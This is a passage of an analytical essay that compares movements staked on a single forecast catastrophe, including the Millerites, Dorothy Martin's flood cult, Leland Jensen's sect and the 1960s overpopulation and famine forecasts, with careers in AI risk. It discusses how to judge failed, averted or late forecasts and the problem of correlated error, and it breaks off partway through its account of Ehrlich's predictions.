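# Past movements that staked themselves on a single predicted catastrophe, and the comparison with AI risk careers

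## Movements built on one forecast, and how to judge them afterwards

Many communities in modern history have organised around the forecast of a single catastrophe. Some expected God to end the world on a stated day. Others expected mass famine, the failure of the world's computers or the decline of oil. More recently, a growing number of people have chosen their careers because they believe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, a danger known as AI risk. Critics often compare them with the earlier groups. The comparison is of little use unless we know what happened to those groups and why the disasters they predicted did not come.

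A *staked movement* is a community that puts most of its people, money and reputation behind one forecast disaster. Such a movement can be right, because the definition depends only on how much it has committed. The definition excludes most people who merely worry about the disaster. A civil defence office that plans for floods, fires and epidemics loses little if the flood never comes, but a staked movement has little else to fall back on if its forecast fails.

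This section compares five cases. Religious groups that set a date for the end, from 1844 onwards, come first because their dates were exact and observers recorded what believers did once the dates had passed. The population movement was an alliance of activists, foundations, aid agencies and researchers that sought to slow population growth from about 1950 to 1994. It is included because governments acted on its forecast and seriously harmed some of the people they governed. Repairing the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, may have averted a disaster, but this case fits the definition least well because most of those who did the work were hired programmers, not campaigners. Peak oil activists expected world oil production to reach a maximum and begin a lasting decline, a forecast anyone could check against published figures. Effective altruism (EA), a community that tries to use evidence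 and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, came to recommend work on AI risk as its main career advice, and it is the only case whose outcome is still unknown.

### Why a forecast disaster may not arrive

When a predicted disaster does not arrive, the simplest explanation is a *failed forecast*, meaning that the reasoning or the facts behind the prediction were wrong. A clear example is the American swine flu programme of 1976, which Hansen and Tickner reconstructed from the literature in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus of 1918–1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in about 1977. According to another theory,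 dangerous strains returned every sixty or seventy years, and no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic following it. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and set aside $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. Since four in five people were unvaccinated, the programme is unlikely to be the reason.

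An *averted disaster* is one that would have happened if people had not prevented it, so from outside it can look like a false alarm. Acid rain comes close to fitting this definition. Several American authors later listed it among baseless scares, but Hansen and Tickner point to a 1996 federal assessment that found sulphur and nitrogen deposition had already harmed sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The harm might have spread if deposition had not fallen. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, even Ben Landau-Taylor, a sceptic about technological doom, treats pollution as a problem that industry solved, calling acid rain a thing of the past and crediting the scrubbers and other equipment that wealthy countries required.

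The predicted disaster may also just be late. A year before the Y2K deadline, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1998) used three old stories to sort warnings. Chicken Little raised the alarm over nothing. The boy who cried wolf had his timing wrong, but there was a wolf. Cassandra was right and nobody believed her. Meadows took the boy's story to mean that one mistaken warning does not make the next one mistaken. None of the three stories fits a warning that fails to come true because people heed it. The Book of Jonah contains one. Jonah announces the fall of Nineveh, the city repents, God spares it, and Jonah is angry.

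The easiest excuse for a failed forecast is that the event is merely late. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025) gives the example of Elon Musk, who predicted every year for about seven years that Tesla cars would drive themselves within roughly a year. Bouchard was writing about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He feared that if AGI failed to appear, believers might keep moving the date, or argue that the forecast had been right all along and that safety work had held the technology back. Either claim could be true in a given case, so it is hard to catch people misusing them. Bouchard concedes that there is no easy way to tell when a reasonable adjustment turns into repeating the same mistake.

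### The day after the deadline

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't arrive on schedule, an outsider can't tell at first whether the forecast was wrong, people averted the danger, or the disaster is late. Suppose that before the deadline the outsider sees a 40% chance that the forecast is wrong, a 20% chance that it describes a real danger that people will avert, a 20% chance that it is right but late, and a 20% chance that it will come true on schedule. If the day passes quietly, the last possibility is eliminated and the others rise in proportion, to 50%, 25% and 25%. The outsider now has more reason to think the forecast wrong, but error is still exactly twice as likely as prevention, because a quiet day was certain under either.

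When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether people prevented it or the threat was never real. *Averting Disaster*, a post on the blog Quiet Babylon, illustrates this with a joke about tiger repellent sold in New York, which seems to work because there are no tigers around. Scientific American reported that on 1 January 2000, visitors to Y2K survival websites were already complaining of "media hype", while officials replied that repair work had averted the problem.

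The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists afterwards, since "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the line with approval. Jonas is right about the purpose of a warning, but his defence applies equally to every alarmist, including those whose disaster was never coming. Judging a forecast therefore takes other evidence. If prevention explains why the disaster didn't happen, places that did little should have fared worse, or tests made before the deadline should have found real faults. If the disaster is only late, the process behind it should still be running, and its forecasters should be able to name a date after which they would abandon the forecast.

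Judging a movement afterwards also requires agreement on what it forecast. In a British parliamentary debate of 1932, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Bombers burned cities and, on Landau-Taylor's figures, about seven percent of Europe's people died, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor counts the prophecy as a failure but credits those who foresaw the bombing. In the same essay, Landau-Taylor describes how forecasts change as they spread. Careful authors state the assumptions behind their scenarios, so events never publicly refute them. Activists, journalists and novelists then repeat the scenarios without the assumptions. The version that matters most is the one members acted on, since judging a movement only by its most careful text is too lenient and judging it by its wildest pamphlet is too harsh.

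### Four questions for every case

Anyone deciding whether to join or fund such a movement would want to know what became of the members of earlier ones, as well as whether the forecasts were right. Landau-Taylor says people give a predicted apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive, after which most lose interest without ever announcing a change of mind, and a few hold out. This is an impression of public opinion at large, unsupported by counts. People who gave up a profession or their savings may behave differently from people who read a frightening book.

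A failed forecast may damage a movement's credibility. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Global Disaster Preparedness Center, 2023) describes a long-standing belief that false alarms make the public sceptical of later warnings and so expose people to more danger. Successful prevention may not earn much gratitude either. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before one, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Later researchers dispute that such votes show what people want. *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (Georgia Tech, 2026) describes work by Short and co-authors, who examined referendums and found support for candidates who put prevention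 first. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent, asked to divide $100 million, gave 48% to preparedness. People may well value prevention in general and still fail to notice when a particular official or movement has achieved it.

Judging a staked movement includes asking what happened to its *adjacent causes*, which are causes that share people, funders or arguments with it, as family planning did with population control. They can gain money and recruits while the alarm lasts, and can later lose their good reputation over a forecast that their own workers never made.

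The remaining question is how actions taken because of the forecast affected other people, who often were not members and had no say. The swine flu vaccinations led to some deaths, according to Hansen and Tickner, and drew resources away from other health risks. One of the government's vaccine advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until clearer signs of an epidemic appeared. The committee never properly discussed the idea, in part because some officials thought distribution would then take too long. In the larger cases, it is worth looking at how a movement treats options like this one, which keep most of the protection and delay the harm.

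### Correlated error

A *correlated error* is a mistake that many people make together because they all rely on the same judgment. Crowds can be wise when people guess separately, because they then err in different directions. When 784 people at a farmers' fair guessed the weight of an ox, the statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess was more accurate than the individual ones. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* retells this story and adds that once people see each other's estimates, they shift towards the common values, and a group that started out biased can end up agreeing firmly on a number far from the truth. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites experiments in which exchanging estimates helped as well as experiments in which it produced herding.

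Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against the outcome in time to correct it. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, studied a similar problem with 2,301 computer simulations of scientific communities. Each simulated scientist sampled an artificial world, built a simple theory of it, and sometimes copied parts of a colleague's theory. The scientists could judge a theory only by its fit to data already collected, while Louis and Dubova could also measure its fit to the whole artificial world. The scientists consistently overrated their theories, and did so even more when they preferred to copy whichever theory looked most successful. Their community then discarded bad theories quickly, but explored less and missed better ones. This suggests that a group can become overconfident without foolish or dishonest members, when sensible people follow whichever idea looks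 best. But simulated scientists have no salaries, friendships or fear of death, so the result doesn't show how large the effect is in any real movement.

Correlated error raises the chance that nobody's career turns out to be useful, even when the expected number of useful careers stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people choose among ten independent causes, each with a 20% chance of mattering, and that every career spent on a cause is useful if the cause matters and useless if it doesn't. If the people spread out evenly, the expected number of useful careers is 10 × 100 × 0.2, or 200. If they all choose one cause, it is 1,000 × 0.2, which is also 200. But the chance that nobody's career is useful is about 11% (0.8^10) when they spread out and 80% when they all choose the same cause.

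Spreading out helps much less if all ten choices depend on the same judgment. Suppose everyone picks causes by a method that has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, each cause has a 40% chance of mattering, and if it is unsound, none of them matters. Each cause still has a 20% chance overall, but there is now about a 50% chance that none of the ten matters.

| How 1,000 people choose | Expected useful careers | Chance that no career is useful |
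|---|---|---|
| Ten independent causes, 100 people each | 200 | about 11% |
| Ten causes resting on one shared method | 200 | about 50% |
| One cause for everybody | 200 | 80% |

*Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that donors who all rely on the charity evaluator GiveWell share any mistakes it makes, however many charities they support. This is a real example of the middle row.

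None of this makes a single bet wrong. If a useful career in one of the ten causes does ten times as much good as a useful career elsewhere, then 1,000 people in that cause have an expected value of 2,000 ordinary useful careers, against 380 if they spread out evenly. The 80% chance of achieving nothing is the price, and it may be worth paying. (The sum assumes that the thousandth person in a cause achieves as much as the first, which is generous to the single bet.)

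A deeper objection to spreading out for safety's sake draws on *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes wanting the world to go well from wanting to be the one who made it go well. In one of its examples, two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a gamble, which saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. A donor who dreads having achieved nothing picks the safe project. If both donors do so, they save four lives and do the little harm twice. If both gamble, they save four lives for certain and do no harm. By the same reasoning, ten communities that each commit to a different cause cover those causes as well as ten communities that each divide their members among all ten. A movement committed to one cause can fairly reply to its critics that other people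 are working on the other causes, provided that this is true.

The reply is weaker when the movement plans to continue after the bet. *Uncorrelated Bets* describes a tempting investment that has a 95% chance of growing tenfold in a year and is otherwise lost entirely. Someone who puts everything into it every year for a century has only about a 0.6% chance of having anything left. One commenter objected that good works are not reinvested like profits, so a charitable community should take the bets with the highest expected value. Another answered that people and reputation do compound. If that is right, the harm from a failed forecast depends heavily on how much it damages credibility, which a calculation that counts only careers leaves out.

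### Which cases people remember

Famous false alarms are an unrepresentative sample of past warnings. Hansen and Tickner report a search for cases in which authorities had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. The search found 88 alleged examples, most from a handful of authors. Only four were confirmed as false alarms: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did not return. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third.

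The count of four is low partly because the test was strict. A case qualified only if a government had acted and later science gave high confidence that there was no danger. The supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism did not qualify because no authority had restricted the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study had also labelled many highly uncertain risks as real without showing actual or potential harm. This is a serious objection and leaves the true number open, but it does not make the list of 88 reliable, since that list counted acid rain as a false alarm.

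Spectacular failures make better stories than quiet successes. Landau-Taylor's essay has paragraphs on nuclear winter and the feared exhaustion of resources, but only one sentence on clean rivers, the end of choking smog, the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals and the end of acid rain. People also forget alarms that never caught on. The essay mentions self-replicating nanomachines and accidents at particle accelerators, which frightened few people and so embarrassed few when nothing happened. Leaving out the successes makes warnings look worse than they were, while leaving out the obscure scares makes them look better, and nobody has a list complete enough to tell which omission is larger. The five movements that staked themselves on one forecast are also famous, and four are over. They can show how people behaved when a deadline passed and who bore the losses, but the share that proved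 wrong can't be used to estimate how often warnings fail.

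## Religious groups that set a date for the end, from 1844 onwards

Researchers have rarely been present when a predicted catastrophe failed to arrive. In the cases they did observe, the believers belonged to small religious groups whose leaders had named the day. No comparable studies of secular movements exist, so this research is the best direct evidence of what believers do after a prediction fails. It is mainly about whether they recruit harder and whether their group survives.

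### The Millerites

William Miller, an American student of the Bible, calculated that Christ would return and the world would end in 1843. He revised the date twice, finally to 22 October 1844. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, puts his following at about 50,000. In the final weeks some farmers left their crops in the fields and some shopkeepers closed their shops.

Miller afterwards confessed his error, but most of his followers still expected Christ soon. Some calculated new dates, including one in 1854, and each time a date passed, fewer people accepted the next one. Hiram Edson, who had waited through the night with other believers in his barn in Port Gibson, New York, found an explanation that lasted longer. He prayed with those who had not gone home, then set out to comfort others nearby. On the way he concluded that Miller had the right day, but that Christ had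 entered the inner room of the heavenly sanctuary on 22 October instead of coming to earth. The people who agreed with Edson became the Seventh-day Adventists, while the Advent Christian Church grew out of the group that had expected Christ in 1854.

Melton calls Edson's move spiritualisation, in which believers decide that the event did happen, but invisibly, so their claim can no longer be refuted. By 1985 the groups that grew out of Miller's movement had several million members, but nearly all were later converts or the descendants of converts, so the total doesn't show how many of the original 50,000 stayed.

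### Dorothy Martin's flood

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a suburb of Chicago, announced that beings from space had warned her of a great flood that would devastate North America on 21 December. She said flying saucers would collect her followers before it began. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about her in a newspaper. They and at least five other observers joined the group, posing as believers. Some attended meetings at Martin's house, and others went to East Lansing, Michigan, where the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian spread her teachings. Of 33 people who came to the East Lansing meetings, the psychologists rated eight as heavily committed, seven as somewhat doubtful and eighteen as hardly members at all.

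The three published their account in 1956 as *When Prophecy Fails*. They reasoned that people who have given up a great deal for a belief can't easily drop it. When events contradict the belief, these people feel a painful inconsistency, which the book calls cognitive dissonance. They can relieve it by winning converts, since a belief seems truer when more people share it. The three expected believers to seek converts in this way only under five conditions: members believe deeply, they have done things for the belief that are hard to undo, the prediction is specific, its failure is undeniable, and members have fellow believers to support them.

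*When Prophecy Fails* reports that this is what happened. No saucer came on the night of 20 December. Before dawn Martin received a message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted them with the news. The book interprets this as a surge of recruiting by people who had previously shown little interest in it.

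Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked the story against Festinger's papers, some newly unsealed, and against UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954 Charles Laughead sent a warning to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none had published it, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September. Martin reported messages from space that told her to spread the news, and she clashed with the local police over her work with high school students. Kelly also compares how the psychologists interpreted two visits to Martin. In early December she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, which the psychologists treated as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, after a saucer had failed to arrive at the first predicted time, she spent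 an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, which they treated as evidence of a recruiting drive.

The observers also helped cause the events they described. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the decisive night he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and could not "afford to doubt", which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after this. Another observer had won the group's trust with an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood.

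An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. The group dissolved, but Martin went on teaching for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy or the message that cancelled it.

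Kelly is most convincing about the recruiting and the researchers' conduct, but the cause of the group's collapse is less certain. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of confinement in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep custody of their children. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) blames these troubles for breaking up the group. Martin's long silence about the flood shows that she abandoned the prophecy, but her followers might not have scattered so quickly if the police and the courts had left them alone.

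In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that the focus on recruiting is too narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies that the 1956 book tested belief in one specific prophecy, and that a general belief in visitors from space was common in such circles before Martin. That reply is fair as far as the book is concerned. But Gulyas's point matters for understanding what becomes of believers, because these three gave up the date and kept the worldview that had made it plausible.

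Psychologists who defend dissonance theory object instead that Festinger never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) makes this point in reply to a New Yorker article that had cited the case as evidence against the theory. The reply also cites a controlled study in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true later believed in his divinity more strongly. This is evidence about individuals, and it gives little reason to expect a group to hold together.

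The charge that the authors knew their claims were false is the hardest to prove. One commenter in *debunking when prophecy fails*, an online discussion, accepted that they had interfered more than they admitted but saw little evidence that they had lied deliberately. The strongest evidence for the charge is in Festinger's next book. A year after describing deserters and half-believers, he wrote that Martin's group had 25 to 30 members who "believed completely" in her messages.

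### Whether groups survive

Researchers had challenged the claim about recruiting long before anyone opened Festinger's papers. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a Pentecostal church that expected a nuclear attack. According to *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983), 135 members went into fallout shelters and 103 stayed underground for 42 days. They came out with their faith intact, decided that God had been testing them, and made no effort to convert anyone. Melton proposed discarding the recruiting claim altogether.

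He kept the idea that groups usually survive, and even argued that such tests tend to strengthen them. In his view, a prophecy is one belief among many, and believers can also fall back on rituals, friendships and a general picture of the world. One of his examples is Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, at the age of 64, that she would bear a holy child. No child was born, and she died within weeks of losing the symptoms of pregnancy. A follower named George Turner explained that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most believers stayed. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820. He lost his credibility when it didn't, but the movement survived.

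Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that scholars came to expect groups to survive failed prophecies because they mostly studied survivors. Researchers can interview members of a sect that lasts, but they may find no trace of one that collapses in a few weeks. Even in the published case studies, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Of the five groups that Melton had offered as examples of survival, Kelly reports that two fell apart immediately, one lost a large part of its membership, and one has a fate nobody can verify, which leaves one clear survivor. A well-known 1999 review has similar problems, listing a Canadian group as a survivor when, according to the review's own source, it no longer existed.

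These counts undermine the word "usually", but they don't show that the failed prophecies caused the groups to end. Local flying saucer clubs of the 1950s often lasted only a few months without any failed date, and Martin's group might have been just as short-lived anyway. To measure the damage done by a failed date, researchers would have to compare groups that set one with similar groups that did not, and a collection of failed prophecies includes only the first kind.

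Kelly also finds that groups fare better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a leader's private revelations or psychic powers. This is plausibly because the first kind of group can still trust its authority after the prophecy fails. The Millerites could blame Miller's arithmetic and go on trusting the Bible, but Martin's followers had only her word for the flood. Southcott's movement is an exception, since she relied heavily on her own visions.

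The Jehovah's Witnesses attached great importance to 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975, and they are still active. *How Prophecy Succeeds* attributes their changes of date more to new readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions, and describes prophecy as their way of finding a divine plan in history. Two studies that Kelly cites found that failed dates hurt their recruiting.

A group may also die out because it made no plans beyond its deadline. Conway Hall, a London ethical society, gives the example of the Catholic Apostolic Church, which expected Christ to return between 1838 and 1855. The church had not arranged to appoint clergy after that, and it died out.

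### Twenty dates in Montana

Robert Balch and other sociologists at the University of Montana watched one group's predictions fail repeatedly. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, led a breakaway sect of the Baha'i faith, a religion founded in nineteenth-century Persia. He announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Some had run up large debts to build shelters, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him. The group met all five of Festinger's conditions.

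Balch and colleagues waited underground with the believers. The predicted time, 5:55, passed almost without comment in the communal shelter, and people began to slip out. At about 8:30 a large party went to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen soon reset the date for 7 May, and that passed too. At the first meeting after the failure, he urged his followers to teach as never before and brought a large box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took any. Recruiting had been the centre of the group's life, and it stopped completely. Yet nobody defected for six months, and those who then left usually gave reasons other than the failed prediction, such as quarrels over doctrine.

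*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) documents twenty predictions that Jensen and his lieutenant Neal Chase made between 1979 and 1995. They had an explanation for every failure. Chase, for instance, predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. Terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with a conventional bomb the following February. Chase found a verse in the Book of Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season", took a season to mean three months, and announced that he had been right to the second. After several more failures, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

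When Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would strike in 1986, his followers built no shelters, and they made excuses before the date as well as after it. In the 1990s they hardly prepared. "I think we're immune to it now," a former officer of the group said. By 1996 Balch and colleagues could find only one member who still put much weight on the predictions. The others were busy with choir practice, a television programme and a governing council that argued over procedure. Balch and colleagues call this goal displacement, in which members of an organisation replace its original purpose with something more achievable, often running the organisation itself. A 1994 membership list had 66 names in Montana and fewer than twenty elsewhere. The total was not much more than half the number who had planned to shelter in 1980.

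### From small sects to secular movements

The five conditions give one reason for caution in applying these studies elsewhere. Experts usually forecast a range of dates or a probability, and evidence against their forecasts arrives gradually. Few secular believers face a deadline as clear as 5:55 p.m. on 29 April, so they may never feel the shock that Festinger was trying to study. They may come to resemble Jensen's followers of the 1990s without first living through a failed prediction like the one in 1980.

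If Kelly is right about accepted authorities, a movement that draws on demography or geology should outlast one that depends on a prophet, because its members can respectably admit a mistaken calculation and keep the science. But people who have learned nothing from the mistake can do the same. Jensen and Chase distinguished between prophecies, which came from God, and their own predictions, which rested on research and logic and could therefore be wrong. A careful scientist would distinguish between data and a forecast in much the same way. An outsider can tell whether forecasters have learned from a mistake only by seeing whether their next forecast changes.

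Melton's confidence that groups survive failed predictions applies less well to staked movements. He allowed that failure would logically be fatal to a group organised around a prediction, but he thought religious groups were rarely like that. A staked movement is closer to his exception because it has, by definition, put most of its resources behind one forecast, though how close depends on what else its members share.

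The gap between leaders and followers in Missoula is probably a better guide, because it doesn't depend on religion. The group's press releases sounded as apocalyptic in 1995 as in 1980, but most members had lost interest without renouncing anything. Landau-Taylor believes the general public treats a predicted apocalypse the same way.

None of these studies covers people who earned a salary from the forecast. Charles Laughead lost his post at a university health centre for promoting Martin's prophecy, and Jensen's followers paid for their own shelters. A professional in a secular movement may have savings and skills that other employers want, which make leaving easier. But if their employer exists because of the forecast, they can lose their job by admitting doubt. Jensen's followers did not run that risk when they left his books in the box.

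## The overpopulation forecast, 1948 to 1972

Unlike the religious groups, which relied on a leader's word for their dates, the people who expected overpopulation to end in mass famine had census tables, and much of what they believed about population growth was correct.

People feared overpopulation long before 1948. In 1798 the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows exponentially while its food supply grows only linearly. In the encyclopedia article *Zero Population Growth*, Derek Hoff credits two best-sellers of 1948, Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* and William Vogt's *Road to Survival*, with briefly reviving Malthus's ideas. Over the next twenty years demographers, foundations and governments took up a more careful version of them, which a biologist then turned into a forecast of famine within a decade.

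### From falling death rates to famine

The argument began with the success of public health programmes, which were rapidly cutting death rates in poor countries. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich used Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, as his main example. In 1946 the island began using the insecticide DDT against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Its death rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954.

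Birth rates stayed high. Leaving migration aside, a population grows by the difference between its birth and death rates, so a country with 30 births and 10 deaths per thousand people each year grows by 2% a year. The growth compounds because the added people have children too. At a steady rate r, a population doubles in ln 2 / r years. World growth peaked at about 2.1% a year between 1965 and 1970, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.021, or 33 years.

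Population growth looked unlikely to slow quickly, for two reasons. About 40% of people in poor countries were under 15, so the number of parents would rise for years even if each couple had fewer children. Demographers also knew that families had become smaller in countries that industrialised, a pattern called the demographic transition, but most doubted that poor countries could wait for it. As Hoff describes their reasoning, rapid population growth kept a country poor, and poverty delayed the changes that would have slowed that growth. In a 1958 study of India, the economists Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover predicted that lower birth rates would raise incomes there substantially.

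The last step, from population growth to famine, was the weakest. Ehrlich wrote that food production in poor countries had kept up with population until about 1958, when "the stork passed the plow". Harvests were bad in 1965 and 1966. In 1966, food per person fell by 2% worldwide and the United States sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India.

Ehrlich was stricter with hopeful evidence than with alarming evidence. He compared people who celebrated a falling birth rate to someone who takes a slightly milder day in December for a sign of spring. Yet he treated two bad harvests as the start of a lasting crisis, and he attributed the recovery expected in 1967, a 5 or 6% rise in food per person, largely to good weather.

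The arithmetic of doubling was correct. If growth continued at that rate for 900 years, there would be about 100 people on every square yard of the planet, including the oceans. Growth therefore has to stop some day. But the famine forecast depended on knowing when it would stop and whether the cause would be fewer births or more deaths, and the arithmetic doesn't show either.

### The doomsday formula of 1960

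In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They thought the human population was growing even faster than compound growth would imply. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as they crowd one another, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. In their model, the growth rate therefore rose with the population, N.

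In ordinary compound growth, the number of people added each year is proportional to N. In their model it is almost exactly proportional to N², so when the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. Each doubling then takes about half of the time left before a fixed date, which means that an endless series of doublings fits into a limited number of years. The solution of their equation is

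N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and t₀ is the date on which the population becomes infinite. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years, and obtained K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was on the 13th. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

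For 1960, t₀ − t is 66.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The formula requires an annual growth rate of k / (t₀ − t), which is 1.5% for 1960.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
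| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% |

Accounts differ about when the formula stopped working. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence within a few years of the paper, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes it as evident from the late 1970s. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, considers the formula right until the 1990s. These dates are compatible, because growth slowed long before the total fell behind. Real growth stopped accelerating in the late 1960s, and during the 1970s it dropped below the rate the formula required. But the real population had started out above the curve and stayed there until about 1994. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in Science titled "World Population: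 Still Ahead of Schedule", nearly twenty years after growth had begun to slow.

The three had been confident partly because they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to modern figures and found that it describes the period from about 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030. On this analysis, they had mistaken a pattern of the industrial era for a law of human history, and could not have told from the curve's close fit to past data that the pattern was about to end.

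Von Foerster and his coauthors expected technology to go on feeding everyone, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the paper ended by urging society to bring families down to a little over two children each. The predicted day passed in November 2026 with just over 8 billion people alive.

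### *Famine 1975!* and *The Population Bomb*

The famine forecast reached the public mainly through two books. William Paddock, an agricultural consultant, and Paul Paddock, a former diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* of October 1968, they saw no prospect of raising harvests or lowering birth rates in time. They expected hungry countries to need more food from 1975 on than the United States could provide.

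The Paddocks therefore asked the American government to ration its food aid by triage. Partridge (1980), in *On the Survival of People and Nations*, quotes their explanation of the term. When casualties overwhelm a battlefield hospital, its doctors set aside the wounded who will die regardless and those who will live without help, and treat the rest. According to the PorPor Books Blog, the Paddocks judged that India, Egypt and Haiti were beyond saving, that the Gambia and Libya could manage alone, and that Pakistan and Tunisia should get food.

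If there had been too little food for everyone, refusing to choose whom to feed would also have led to deaths, and Partridge accepts that donors would have needed some way to choose. He objects to treating a country as a patient. Indians were unlikely to accept starvation peacefully while American ships unloaded grain for their neighbours in Karachi. The Paddocks also called disaster inevitable in some countries partly because of "inadequate leadership", which can change. They praised the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos as Asia's freest democracy, five years before Marcos imposed martial law. Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, objected to triage because poor countries still had unused capacity to grow food.

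Partridge's most practical point is that an army doctor has to decide once, while a donor can reconsider at every harvest. The swine flu committee had a similar choice in 1976, when one of its advisers suggested storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer. The Paddocks' plan would have given up the chance to reconsider based on a forecast, and an error would have done India enormous harm.

In January 1970 William Paddock told the Rotary Club of Milwaukee that famines were "absolutely inevitable" and would come "sooner or later", according to The Milwaukee Journal's *World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says* (1970). A forecast with no date commits a forecaster to much less than a book title that names a year.

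Ehrlich's book sold more than 2 million copies, according to a historian's essay in The Conversation. In the first edition, he wrote that nobody could prevent large famines "in the next decade or so". He dismissed as fantasy an Indian diplomat's hope that India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He also quoted Raymond Ewell, an expert who could not see how India would feed 200 million more people by 1980 but thought it might manage by 1990 or 2000.

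In a 1971 revised edition, Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

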